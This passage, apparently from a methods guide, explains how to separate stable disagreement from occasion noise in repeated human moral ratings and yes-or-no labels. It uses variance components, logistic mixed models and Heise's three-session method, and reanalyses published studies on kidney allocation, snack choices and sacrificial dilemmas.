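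One possible reason this still isn't 45% is that some raters spread their answers over the whole scale while others stay near the middle. If two people rank the faces identically but spread their answers differently, their ratings correlate perfectly, yet the variance model counts part of the difference between them as a rater-by-face interaction. The same can happen with moral ratings. If raters in the invented study stretched the scale by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 30%, this would add 0.3² × 1.2 = 0.11 to s²cr, about an eighth of the 0.9. An analyst can check for this by plotting each rater's labels against the case averages and comparing the slopes.

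Both indices also depend on which cases the researchers chose. Kramer and colleagues got a bi₁ of 0.31 for attractiveness, compared with 0.49 in Hönekopp's first experiment, and they suggest that their wider range of ages gave raters more to agree about. Adding the atrocities and trivial faults that doubled s²c would lower bi₁ in the moral example from 0.43 to 0.27 without anyone changing their mind. Because the indices leave out the residual, they would also be the same if occasion noise were ten times as large. A report should therefore give the components alongside any index.

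### Which index to use for moral ratings

The choice between bi₁ and bi₂ depends on what the rater component means, and opinions differ on that. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people describe the effects of artworks, leaves the question open.

*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that levels don't only reflect how people use the scale. The researchers reanalysed ratings of pictures by Australian twins, some of whom had also rated the same faces on a question unrelated to beauty. People who gave high ratings on one question tended to give high ratings on the other, which suggests a habit in how they use the scale. But after the researchers removed the part of each person's level that the other question predicted, genetic differences still accounted for 27% to 29% of the variance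 in levels, hardly less than before. Something more specific than a tendency to give high ratings seems to be heritable, though the researchers acknowledge that one control question can't remove every general tendency.

Reporting both indices is safest for moral ratings. If the only problem were that some level differences are habits, the right figure for the invented study would lie between 0.43 and 0.50. Differences in how widely raters spread their answers could bring it below 0.43.

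The twin study also shows that researchers can separate all the components without repeating every image. For example, participants saw only 15 of the abstract images twice. Stable differences between people accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 35% for scenes and 44% for faces. These figures are probably too high for people in general, because the researchers dropped anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5.

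### The missing study of moral ratings

No published study seems to report all of these components for graded ratings of how right or wrong acts are. *Analytic racecraft* (Martinez, 2024) comes closest. It split the variance in ratings of how racist anti-immigrant tweets were. Across three studies with a total of 1,211 participants, disagreement was much larger than agreement within each racial category.

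According to a news report on the work, *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025), participants rated how racist each tweet was from 1 to 9 in three separate blocks. White participants gave lower ratings on average than Black and Latino participants, but people within each group disagreed as much as the whole sample did. A good part of the disagreement was over how to rank the tweets, so it belongs to the rater-by-case component. Participants mostly agreed that aggressively worded tweets were more racist.

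This is strong evidence that stable pattern differences can be large for morally loaded material. It is weaker evidence about occasion noise. In the first study, Martinez excluded 62 of 368 participants, mostly or entirely because their repeated ratings were too inconsistent, so noise among the rest is bound to be lower than among ordinary raters.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, had people rate six sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart, but analysed correlations and changes in ratings instead of variance components. Six cases would also have been too few to estimate s²c. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) split the variance in college students' repeated answers to opinion questions. Among white students, 41% came from individual students answering particular questions differently on different occasions.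 That is more than the 31% in the invented example, although some of those students may have changed their opinions permanently. The same component was smaller for Latino students, at 1.29 compared with 1.56 for white students, so a single estimate of temporary variation may not suit every group of raters.

Until someone publishes a full split for moral ratings, a project has no reliable figures to borrow and has to estimate its own.

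### The ends of the scale

When wrongness is rated from 1 to 7, ratings of the clearest cases can't vary much because their averages are close to an end of the scale. If a case averages m, the variance of its labels can't exceed (7 − m)(m − 1). This limit is 9 for a case that averages 4, but only 0.2 × 5.8 = 1.16 for one that averages 6.8, which is about half the variance of 2.3 that the labels for a typical case have in the invented study.

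The ceiling also hides occasion noise. Suppose a rater's feeling about a murder averages 7 and has a day-to-day variance of 1.1, but she must record anything above 7 as a 7. Her labels then capture only the variation below 7, so their variance drops to about 0.37. She looks three times as consistent about the murder as about a white lie, even though her feelings about both vary equally.

Real ratings show the expected pattern, varying less toward the ends of the scale than in the middle. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, people rated how permissible various acts were. Neutral acts averaged 8.41, near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.66 between people. Accidental harms averaged 4.98, with a standard deviation of 1.56, and intentional harms averaged 2.59, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Some of this narrowing must reflect real agreement, since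 people do agree more about deliberate cruelty than about accidents. Ratings from one occasion can't show how much comes from agreement and how much from the limits of the scale, and they don't measure retest noise.

A single estimate of s²e can therefore mislead. The 1.1 in the example might be the average of 0.4 for ten clearly wrong acts and 1.45 for the other twenty. For a case in the middle of the scale whose labels have a variance of 2.5, subtracting 1.1 would put stable disagreement at 1.4 instead of the correct 1.05.

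To check whether noise varies with a case's average rating, the analyst can calculate the noise for each case as half the average squared change between sessions and plot it against that average. With 60 raters, each noise estimate has a standard error of about 18%, which is precise enough to show whether noise is higher in the middle of the scale than at the ends. If it is, the report should give separate components for cases near the ends and cases in the middle. Dropping the extreme cases would be wrong if the labelling job contains such cases, because their labels are more repeatable, whatever the reason.

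A scale with no upper limit avoids the ceiling effect but brings back the problem with damages, where equally outraged people named very different sums. Most of the extra variance would go into the rater component, and people would then disagree about what it means.

The other option is a model designed for ordered answers, such as a *cumulative probit* model. It treats the seven answers as ranges of an unobserved continuous judgment, and estimates the cutoffs between those ranges together with the variance components. An act so bad that everyone gives it a 7 no longer counts as evidence that raters are consistent, since their underlying judgments could differ widely above the last cutoff. The components are in units of the underlying judgment, not scale points, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.9 and 1.1 in the example.

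Such a model can also give each rater separate cuts, which helps with raters who avoid the extremes or bunch their answers together. It doesn't help with someone like Ben, who gives a 5 to faults he considers small. Moving all of his cuts down by one unit changes his labels exactly as making him one unit more severe would, so we can't tell the two apart from any set of wrongness ratings, however many times he repeats them.

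## Estimating the components from yes-or-no and two-option labels

Many projects ask whether an act is wrong, or which of two people should get help, and record each answer as 1 or 0 instead of using a scale. The mean-square formulas still work on such labels, and the residual mean square is half the flip rate, because two labels that differ always differ by 1. A yes-or-no label doesn't show how strongly the rater leaned, so the estimates are rougher than those from ratings, but the split for a single case is simple enough to work out by hand.

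### Splitting the variance for one case

Suppose a rater labels a certain act 1 ("wrong") on a proportion p of occasions and 0 on the rest. Her labels average p, and so do their squares, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. The variance of her labels is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). If P is the average of p over all raters, the same reasoning gives a variance of P(1 − P) for everyone's labels together.

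The average of p(1 − p) over raters is P minus the average of p². The variance of p between raters is the average of p² minus P². Adding the two cancels the average of p² and leaves P − P², so

P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term on the right is occasion noise. The second is stable differences between raters. It combines level differences and stable pattern differences, because one case isn't enough to separate them.

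A retest estimates occasion noise directly. If a rater answers "wrong" with probability p each time, the rater switches from "wrong" to "not wrong" with probability p(1 − p), and the other way with the same probability. The expected flip rate is therefore twice the average of p(1 − p) across raters. Two different raters picked at random disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the average of p. Occasion noise as a share of the variance is the rate at which raters disagree with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagree with each other.

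Suppose half the raters call the nurse's lie wrong 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Then P is 0.6 and the total variance is 0.24. The noise variance is the average of 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15, and the variance of p is 0.09. Raters change their own answers 30% of the time and disagree with each other 48% of the time, so noise makes up 30/48 of the variance, or 63%.

One minus that ratio is a version of kappa. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, call it the intraclass kappa and explain it with the example of two obstetricians who classify the same recordings of fetal heart rate. In a retest of one moral case, the raters correspond to the recordings and the two sessions to the obstetricians. Like a retest correlation, this kappa should be calculated separately for each case. Pooling the cases in the invented dataset where no rater had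 a settled view would give 0.16 instead of 0.

Estimates for single cases are imprecise. If 60 raters label a case twice and 20% of them change their label, the 95% interval for the flip rate runs from about 10% to 30%. With labels split 70 to 30, two raters disagree 42% of the time, so occasion noise could account for anywhere from about 25% to 70% of the variance. Dividing the average flip rate across many cases by the average disagreement between raters on those cases gives a much steadier estimate.

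### Kidney choices repeated up to twenty times

The earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used many more repeats than an ordinary retest. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six choices appeared in every session, once each in the first experiment and twice each in the second. The researchers analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 in the first experiment and 52 of 82 in the second. Patients in the first experiment differed in decades of life gained, dependent children, past drinking and serious crimes. Those in the second differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards and weight.

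The researchers measured *stability*, the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient she chose more often. Average stability was about 99% or higher for the uncontested choices and ranged from 85.8% to 89.7% for the four choices that divided people.

According to the abstract of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants changed their answers to contested choices around 10–18% of the time, though the averages in the paper's tables imply 10–14%. Both ranges measure how often participants departed from their usual answer, whereas a flip rate is the share of pairs of a person's answers that differ. Someone who chose the same patient nine times out of ten departed from her usual answer 10% of the time. Her ten answers form 45 pairs, and the answers differ in nine of them, so her flip rate is 20%.

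Stability also depends on the number of repeats. A participant who tossed a coin every time would score 100% after one answer. Her expected score would be 75% after two answers, 62% after ten and 59% after twenty, because stability is the share of her answers that match whichever answer she gave more often. Stability is therefore biased upwards, most of all with few repeats, and stability scores can't be compared between studies with different numbers of repeats.

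If a participant's stability over n answers is s, then s(1 − s) estimates her p(1 − p), but on average it is only (n − 1)/n times the true value. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes this bias from the variance split. In the example of nine answers out of ten, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and multiplying by 10/9 gives 0.10, which is half the flip rate of 20%.

The researchers didn't split the variance, but their published averages allow an approximate split. In one contested choice, patient A would gain 25 years of life and B would gain 20, while B had waited longer and would be able to work more. A was favoured in 63.2% of all answers, so the total variance is 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.233. Stability averaged 85.8% with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. If s is a participant's stability, the average of s(1 − s) is 0.858 × 0.142 − 0.141² = 0.102. Participants averaged about 18 answers to each repeated choice,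 so the correction multiplies this by 18/17, giving 0.108. Occasion noise then makes up 46% of the variance, or 44% without the correction.

| Repeated choice | Split of answers | Average stability (SD) | Total variance | Occasion noise | Noise as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, first contested | 63–37 | 85.8% (14.1) | 0.233 | 0.108 | 46% |
| Second experiment, second contested | 53–47 | 86.4% (14.4) | 0.249 | 0.102 | 41% |
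| Second experiment, third contested | 72–28 | 87.9% (14.5) | 0.202 | 0.090 | 45% |
| First experiment, most contested | 59–41 | 89.7% (15.1) | 0.242 | 0.078 | 32% |
| Second experiment, first uncontested | 99–1 | 99.0% (3.8) | 0.008 | 0.009 | All |

In the first row, two participants would disagree 47% of the time, and one participant would disagree with herself 22% of the time. A little over half of the variance comes from stable differences between people. The sample is small, and a rough 95% interval for the noise share is 35% to 58%. The calculation also counts a lasting change of view as noise. *Moral Change or Noise?*, the larger kidney study, addresses this problem.

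In the last row, the estimated noise slightly exceeds the total, which is possible because the two figures come from rounded averages that weight participants differently. Nobody seems to have consistently preferred the less popular patient. A participant who did would have chosen that patient about ten times even after completing only half the sessions, but only seven or eight of the roughly 920 answers went that way, so a lone dissenting label on such a case is probably a slip.

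Inconsistency wasn't confined to a few careless people. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six choices. Yet on the first contested choice, 20 people always chose the same patient, while four chose their usual patient less than 60% of the time, about what coin-tossing would produce. (The published counts for this choice add up to 55 people, so they are slightly off.)

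The researchers argue that individual instability makes it hard to be certain of a group result as close as 53% to 47%. In this experiment, however, most of the uncertainty came from choosing only 52 people to represent a population, which gives the 53% a standard error of about 5 points. The participants' inconsistency adds almost nothing, because it averages out over so many answers. If each person had answered only once, the standard error would have been about 7 points.

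A second analysis in the same paper makes people look even less consistent. The researchers trained a model on each session to predict that participant's choices, then compared models from different sessions. In the second experiment, two models of the same participant agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73.4% for models of two different participants. The researchers were surprised that the gap was so small, but the models of different participants learned from all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same participant learned from only 60 answers each and so made more modelling errors. Even for an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, single-session models agreed only 88.6% of the time, so the repeated choices are better evidence of how often people contradict themselves.

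### Noise near indifference

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. In the second experiment, average stability was 93.1% over all repeated choices and 92.1% when the researchers counted only answers that took at least nine seconds. Misclicks are also unlikely to explain many of them, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back less than 2% of the time. A large number of differences between the patients isn't enough to cause instability either, since one of the uncontested choices involved patients who differed in all five respects.

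The results fit better with the idea that participants changed their answers on close calls. From each participant's choices, the researchers estimated how much weight she gave to each feature, and added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. Across the contested choices in the second experiment, participants answered more consistently when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This correlation is partly circular because the weights came from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated choices. Someone who wavered between two patients would therefore tend to get similar scores for them.

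Experiments on gambling avoid the circularity. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each participant valued different sums of money from her choices between 20 pairs of lotteries. They then found that, on 37 other pairs, participants chose less consistently when these estimates implied that the two lotteries were almost equally attractive to them. Lotteries aren't moral cases, but their explanation doesn't depend on money. If the mental process that compares two options is noisy, a small disturbance can reverse a narrow preference but not a strong one.

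In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) express the same idea with an indifference point, the sum of money that a person values exactly as much as a given lottery. Noise shifts that point up or down on each occasion. When she chooses between the lottery and an offer of money, she takes the money if the offer is above the shifted point. If the offer equals her usual indifference point and the noise is symmetrical, she takes the money half the time. For a moral rater, the corresponding point is how bad an act must be before she calls it wrong.

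If the noise follows the bell-shaped *logistic* distribution, as many statistical models assume, a rater flips 50% of the time on a case exactly at her threshold, 21% of the time on a case two units away, and 3.5% of the time on a case four units away. Occasion noise therefore depends on the combination of rater and case. A rater can be steady about torture but erratic about a white lie that someone else finds easy to judge.

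*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that a rater's answers near the line between her two choices carry the most information about where that line is, but are also the least repeatable. If someone trying to learn her moral rule from her labels dropped the unstable cases, they would lose the answers that show how she weighs one consideration against another.

Some people may also vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked participants the same question several times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated. A large majority still changed some answers, and they can't all have forgotten the previous one. A rater who thinks two patients have equal claims might likewise give the kidney first to one and then to the other, because that seems fair. Her labels would look noisy even though her view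 hadn't changed.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doubt that deliberate mixing explains most inconsistency. When participants said how they wanted to mix two lotteries, their answers didn't match how often they chose each lottery over repeated decisions. In another experiment, participants could let a coin decide for them, but they did so only 4.5% of the time when it carried a cost. They chose a free coin toss more often when the researchers halved all the prizes, which made the lotteries closer in value. A labelling project could offer "either is acceptable" as a third answer in part of the retest. If raters repeatedly choose it on cases where other raters keep changing their answers, many of those changes probably reflect indifference, which the project can record instead of treating as noise.

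### Contested cases that nobody finds difficult

A case can divide a group even if nobody in it finds the case a close call, as in the invented dataset where every rater had fixed, unrelated views. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) reanalysed a snack experiment that the economist John Clithero published in 2018 and found real answers that came close to this pattern.

In one task, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a 3 Musketeers bar, answering ten times per snack. Si tabulated the answers for two of the snacks.

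| Fruit snacks preferred to 3 Musketeers? | M&M's preferred to 3 Musketeers? | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, all ten times | No, all ten times | 9 |
| No, all ten times | Yes, all ten times | 6 |
| Yes, all ten times | Yes, all ten times | 7 |
| No, all ten times | No, all ten times | 4 |
| Any other pattern | Any other pattern | 5 |

Of the 26 people who never changed their answer about the snacks, 13 preferred M&M's and 13 preferred the 3 Musketeers bar, so a single round of answers would have looked like coin tosses. Even if the other five people did toss a coin every time, occasion noise would account for less than a fifth of the variance in the answers about M&M's. It accounts for about 41% for the kidney choice that split 53 to 47. Both questions divided people about equally, but individuals were more often torn over the kidney choice. People can easily remember their answer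 to such a simple question and repeat it all ten times, so the snack data may understate the noise, though probably not by enough to explain the difference.

Treating a divided group as one wavering person can also make a comparison look difficult when it isn't. In another of Clithero's tasks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. A single person whose choices depended only on how much she liked each snack would choose KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, because she would differ most in how much she liked those two. Si shows that a mixture of chocolate lovers and fruit lovers could produce the observed percentages even if none of them found any comparison hard. An analyst who treated the group as one person might instead conclude from the 61% that KitKat and fruit snacks are unusually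 hard to compare.

Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 41.8% broke the rule for a single person, but differences in taste could explain every one. That doesn't prove that differences in taste were the cause, because a mixture of tastes can fit two thirds of all possible results for three options. The ten repeated answers are stronger evidence because they show directly that people held firm and opposite preferences. Someone who calls a moral case "ambiguous" because its labels split 60 to 40 also needs evidence from repeated answers.

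### Logistic mixed models

Calculations for one case at a time don't use the fact that the same raters judged many cases. A *logistic mixed model* does. It has the same effects as the model for ratings, but they add up to the log odds of answering "wrong", log(p/(1 − p)), instead of to the label itself:

log odds = μ + case effect + rater effect + rater-by-case effect + rater-by-occasion effect

In lme4, the command is

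`glmer(wrong ~ session + (1 | case) + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:case) + (1 | rater:session), family = binomial)`

As with ratings, the rater-by-case term needs repeated labels.

The formula has no residual, because once p is fixed, chance alone decides the label. Analysts usually add a residual by assuming a hidden continuous judgment, as the cumulative probit model does for ratings. On this *latent scale*, the rater answers "wrong" whenever her judgment is above zero, and each judgment includes passing noise from a logistic distribution with a variance of π²/3, about 3.29. Analysts fix this variance by convention to set the unit of the scale, so it is the same for consistent and erratic raters. When raters are more consistent, the other effects have larger variances.

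Shares of variance on the latent scale are not shares of the variance in the labels. Suppose the rater and rater-by-case variances add up to 3.29, and ignore session-wide moods. On the latent scale, stable differences then make up half of the variance between labels for the same case. Converting to the labels themselves takes four steps:

1. Draw a large number of imaginary raters from a normal distribution with a variance of 3.29, centred on the log odds for the case.
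2. Convert each rater's log odds into a probability p.
3. Average p(1 − p) to get the occasion noise.
4. Take the variance of p to get the stable differences.

| Log odds for the typical rater | Share of "wrong" labels | Stable share, latent scale | Stable share, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 26% |

The stable share is lower in the labels than on the latent scale because a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how strongly a rater feels. Two raters with latent judgments of 4 and 8 are far apart on that scale, but both say "wrong" nearly every time. In the more lopsided case, most of the stable differences between raters are of this kind.

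The table also shows why an average on the latent scale can't be converted directly into a percentage of labels. Log odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 95%, but only 88% of the labels are "wrong", because raters more lenient than average lower the percentage more than stricter raters raise it. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) explains this effect and recommends simulation for the most accurate conversion when no exact formula exists.

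They also describe a second version of the residual variance, which for yes-or-no labels is 1/(P(1 − P)) instead of π²/3. It is 4 for an evenly divided case and larger for a lopsided one. Using it would lower the stable share in the first row from 50% to 45% for the same raters and labels, so a paper that reports an intraclass correlation from a logistic model should state which residual it used.

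The fixed residual also makes comparisons between models risky. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* warns that adding predictors to a logistic model changes its scale, so the variances before and after can't be compared. Adding the rater-by-case term also changes the scale, so the variance for cases will usually rise even though the cases differ no more than before. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns against putting latent-scale correlations directly into sample-size formulas, which require the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes.

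The latent scale should also be used only where a continuous quantity could plausibly underlie the yes-or-no outcome. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion for sample size calculations*, a paper on malaria trials, cites this advice from the statistician Harvey Goldstein. The scale suits "Is this act wrong?" because acts can be more or less wrong. For questions with no obvious underlying quantity, such as "Does this text mention a religion?", the split of P(1 − P) is safer because it doesn't assume a latent scale.

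With only two labels for each rater and case, lme4's approximation can badly underestimate large variances. A good check is to simulate two sessions of labels from the fitted model and compare how often the simulated and real labels flip between sessions. If 30% of the simulated labels flip but only 20% of the real ones do, the model overestimates the raters' inconsistency and underestimates their stable differences.

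## Telling a change of mind from occasion noise

Ana rated the nurse's lie 2 on day 1 and 4 on day 15. With only two sessions, nobody can tell whether she was irritable on day 15 or had come to think worse of the lie. Both go into the residual variance s²e as noise, but a project should treat them differently. If Ana's labels scatter around one settled view, their average is the best estimate of it, but if she changed her mind, her latest label is the best guide to what she thinks now.

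A third session helps because a new view lasts longer than a mood. If Ana was only irritable on day 15, her label on day 29 should be back near 2. Across many raters, noise alone would make labels four weeks apart differ no more than labels two weeks apart, whereas lasting changes accumulate, so the differences grow with the gap.

### Heise's three-session method

The sociologist David Heise turned this idea into a formula in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* (1969). Suppose many raters label one case in three sessions, and r12 is the correlation between their labels in the first two. In Heise's model, *reliability* is the share of the variance in one session's labels that reflects the views raters hold at the time. The rest is noise. *Stability* is the correlation between raters' views in one session and their views in another. Noise dilutes the correlation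 between labels, so

r12 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2

r23 = reliability × stability from 2 to 3

r13 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2 × stability from 2 to 3

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

The stability from the first session to the third is then r13² / (r12 × r23). Suppose labels in neighbouring sessions correlate at 0.66. A project with only two sessions could not tell whether this reflects steady views with noisy labels, drifting views with exact labels, or something in between. The correlation between the first and third sessions distinguishes these possibilities.

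| r12 and r23 | r13 | Reliability | Stability from 1 to 3 | What the raters are like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | Views are stable and labels are noisy |
| 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.69 | Some of each |
| 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.44 | Labels are almost exact and views drift |

In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera applied the method to 74 adults who took a family planning test once before a training course and twice afterwards. People learn different amounts from a course, so their scores before and after may correlate weakly even if the test is precise. An analyst with only one retest might mistake that weak correlation for a sign that the test is unreliable. The calculation needs no special software, though R Documentation's *heise* page describes a function that returns the reliability and all three stabilities.

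*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that the method's estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when views are unstable. With 60 raters and one case, a rough 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0.48 to 0.90 in the first row of the table and from 0.7 to 1.4 in the last. A reliability above 1 is impossible, but the formula can produce one by chance. The intervals overlap, so 60 raters may not be enough to distinguish the two extremes on a single case. Averaging each of the three correlations over all the cases before dividing is better.

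The other weakness is the assumption behind the third line, that a rater's next view depends only on her present one. Small departures from this assumption can cause a large bias. For example, some raters may move away from their usual view and later return to it. If views correlate at 0.90 between neighbouring sessions and 0.88 between the first and third, instead of the 0.81 that the model implies, a true reliability of 0.74 is estimated as 0.68. Memory causes the opposite error. Suppose views never change, so all three correlations should be 0.66, but raters remember some answers from the previous session and none from two sessions back, which raises r12 and r23 to 0.70. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.74 and a stability of 0.89, and the analyst wrongly concludes that views drifted.

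Checking the assumption requires at least four sessions. If the model is right, r13 × r24 equals r14 × r23, so a clear mismatch means the model is wrong.

### The same test for yes-or-no labels

For two-option labels, counting patterns of answers is enough to tell a change of mind from occasion noise. Suppose 60 raters each judge 30 cases in three sessions, which gives 1,800 sets of three answers. In some sets, two answers match and one differs. If a rater has a fixed chance of saying "wrong" each time, the odd answer is equally likely to come first, second or last. If she changed her mind for good, it comes first or last, because an odd answer in the middle would mean that she changed her mind and then changed it back.

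| | All changes are noise | Half the changes last |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer three times | 1,260 | 1,170 |
| Odd answer first | 180 | 270 |
| Odd answer in the middle | 180 | 90 |
| Odd answer last | 180 | 270 |
| Flip rate, sessions 1 and 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Flip rate, sessions 2 and 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Flip rate, sessions 1 and 3 | 20% | 30% |

Neighbouring sessions give a flip rate of 20% in both columns, so an analyst would estimate occasion noise at half that, 0.10. The share of sets in which only the middle answer differs is a better estimate, because it leaves out most lasting changes. It is 0.10 in the first column and 0.05 in the second.

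### Six dilemmas, three times

The fullest published study of this kind is Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). Its one direct precursor was *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), in which Erik Helzer and colleagues asked 122 adults whether it was appropriate to sacrifice someone or something in each of five dilemmas, then asked again at least eight days later. Each person's average yes-or-no answer in the first session correlated at 0.66 with their average in the second, and Helzer and colleagues concluded that people's judgments were highly consistent.

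Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong studied individual judgments using six dilemmas in which one person's death would save others. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient during routine surgery and use his organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the character should do it, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning neither. Sessions were six to eight days apart. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two sessions to make participants less likely to recognise the stories.

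Of 461 people recruited online, mostly in Britain, 288 completed two sessions and passed the attention checks, and 241 completed three.

| | Sessions 1 and 2 | Sessions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 288 | 241 |
| Average correlation for one dilemma | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ratings that changed at all | 49% | 43% |
| Average size of a change | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Ratings that crossed the midpoint | 14% | 12% |

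Between the first two sessions, the share of ratings that crossed the midpoint ranged from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for the gas dilemma. The average crossing covered 3.6 points, more than half the scale, so these weren't mostly people moving between 3 and 5. If one dilemma were used to classify people as willing or unwilling to sacrifice one person to save five, about one in seven would be classified differently a week later.

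Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that their 0.66 matches the earlier result, but the two figures measure different things. Helzer and colleagues correlated averages over five dilemmas, in which temporary shifts in a person's answers partly cancel out, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings of one dilemma at a time. For the figures to match, the individual answers in the earlier study must have been less repeatable, which is unsurprising because they were yes or no. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also compared their figure with retest correlations for moral questionnaires, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and found no sign that judgments of dilemmas are unusually unstable. But many of those correlations were for scores that combine several questions, so this comparison also sets combined scores against single ratings.

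The inconsistency was widespread. Only 5% of participants gave all six dilemmas the same rating twice. 46% never crossed the midpoint, close to the 40% expected if everyone had had the same 14% chance of crossing on every dilemma, so a small group of careless people can't have produced most of the crossings. When a rating moved but stayed on the same side of the midpoint, it became more extreme 45% of the time, so participants didn't simply become more sure of themselves.

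### Did people change their minds for reasons?

People may have switched sides in 14% of judgments because they found a good argument, which is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this explanation in three ways.

They asked participants directly at the end of the third session. Nearly half (46.5%) had thought about the dilemmas outside the study or discussed them with someone, and 16.2% said this had changed their mind about at least one. Those who reported a change of mind accounted for 16.7% of the rating changes and 18.8% of the crossings between the first two sessions, with similar shares between the second and third.

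Less than a fifth of the changes can therefore be traced to people who reported a change of mind, and some of those were probably noise too. But the question may be a poor measure of changes of mind, because the people who reported one made up 16.2% of the sample and so made hardly more than their share of the changes. Either they misremembered, or their reasons changed their ratings too little to be distinguished from noise. It would have been more useful to ask which dilemma they had reconsidered.

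Participants also completed three measures of thinking style: openness to evidence against one's own beliefs, enjoyment of difficult thinking, and a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of them predicted who changed their ratings, though two weakly predicted crossings, in opposite directions. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that people changed their ratings for reasons. Reflective people may be more willing to revise a judgment, but they may also have thought harder the first time and have less to revise. The short scale for enjoyment of thinking was also unreliable (Cronbach's alpha = 0.47).

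The most informative of the three tests checked whether changes lasted. If people find a reason to change a judgment, the new judgment should last. Instead, the odds that a rating changed between the second and third sessions were 3.11 times as high if it had already changed between the first and second. For crossings, the odds were 4.94 times as high. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong took this as evidence against the idea that people had changed their ratings for reasons.

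Occasion noise alone can produce an odds ratio of that size. In a simple model, raters never change their minds and are all equally noisy. Each gives her usual rating 70% of the time, the next point up 15% of the time and the next point down 15% of the time. About 47% of ratings then change from one session to the next, close to the real figure, and the odds ratio is 2.9. It exceeds 1 because both comparisons use the second session, so one unusual rating there produces two changes, one away from the usual rating and one back to it.

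Differences in noise raise the ratio further. A rater who finds the gas dilemma a close call will keep changing her answer, while a rater with a firm view won't. The statistical model allowed for raters who were noisier on every dilemma and for dilemmas that were noisier for every rater, but not for one rater being torn over one dilemma.

A high odds ratio also doesn't show that few changes lasted. In the invented yes-or-no data, the ratio is 7 when all changes are noise, but it is still 1.4 when half of them are permanent. Rehren was more cautious in his thesis, which reported an earlier analysis of the data used in the later article, than the article was. He wrote that such tests could have supported the explanation from reasons but couldn't reject it. Someone might have found one good reason in the first week and a better one in the second.

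### What the first and third sessions reveal

Heise's formula would answer the question about persistence more directly, but neither the thesis nor the article gives r13. Anyone can calculate it from the public data, because the code printed in the thesis matches each person's answers across the sessions. They can also approximate it from the published results.

Rehren predicted the change in each rating between the second and third sessions from the change between the first and second, this time keeping track of direction. The slope was −0.39, which means that a rating that had risen by one point tended to fall back by 0.39. If ratings are equally spread out in all three sessions,

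slope = (r12 + r23 − r13 − 1) / (2 − 2 × r12)

If views are fixed and only noise changes the answers, the slope is −0.5, because on average half of each change is an error in the second session, and that half disappears in the third. In the last row of the table for Heise's method, where nearly all the change is drift, the slope is −0.18. The slope in the real data is much closer to −0.5.

For the 241 people who completed all three sessions, r12 was 0.67 and r23 was 0.74. With a slope of −0.39, r13 must be about 0.67, so

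reliability = 0.67 × 0.74 / 0.67 = 0.74

stability from 1 to 3 = 0.67² / (0.67 × 0.74) = 0.90 (from unrounded figures)

On these estimates, noise made up about four fifths of the average squared change between the first two sessions and almost all of it between the second and third. The published confidence interval for the slope corresponds to a reliability of 0.71 to 0.78 and a stability of 0.81 to 0.97, but the true uncertainty is larger because r12 and r23 are also estimates. The assumption of equal spread looks reasonable, since the sizes of the changes and the correlations together imply a variance of about 3.9 squared scale points in both pairs of sessions.

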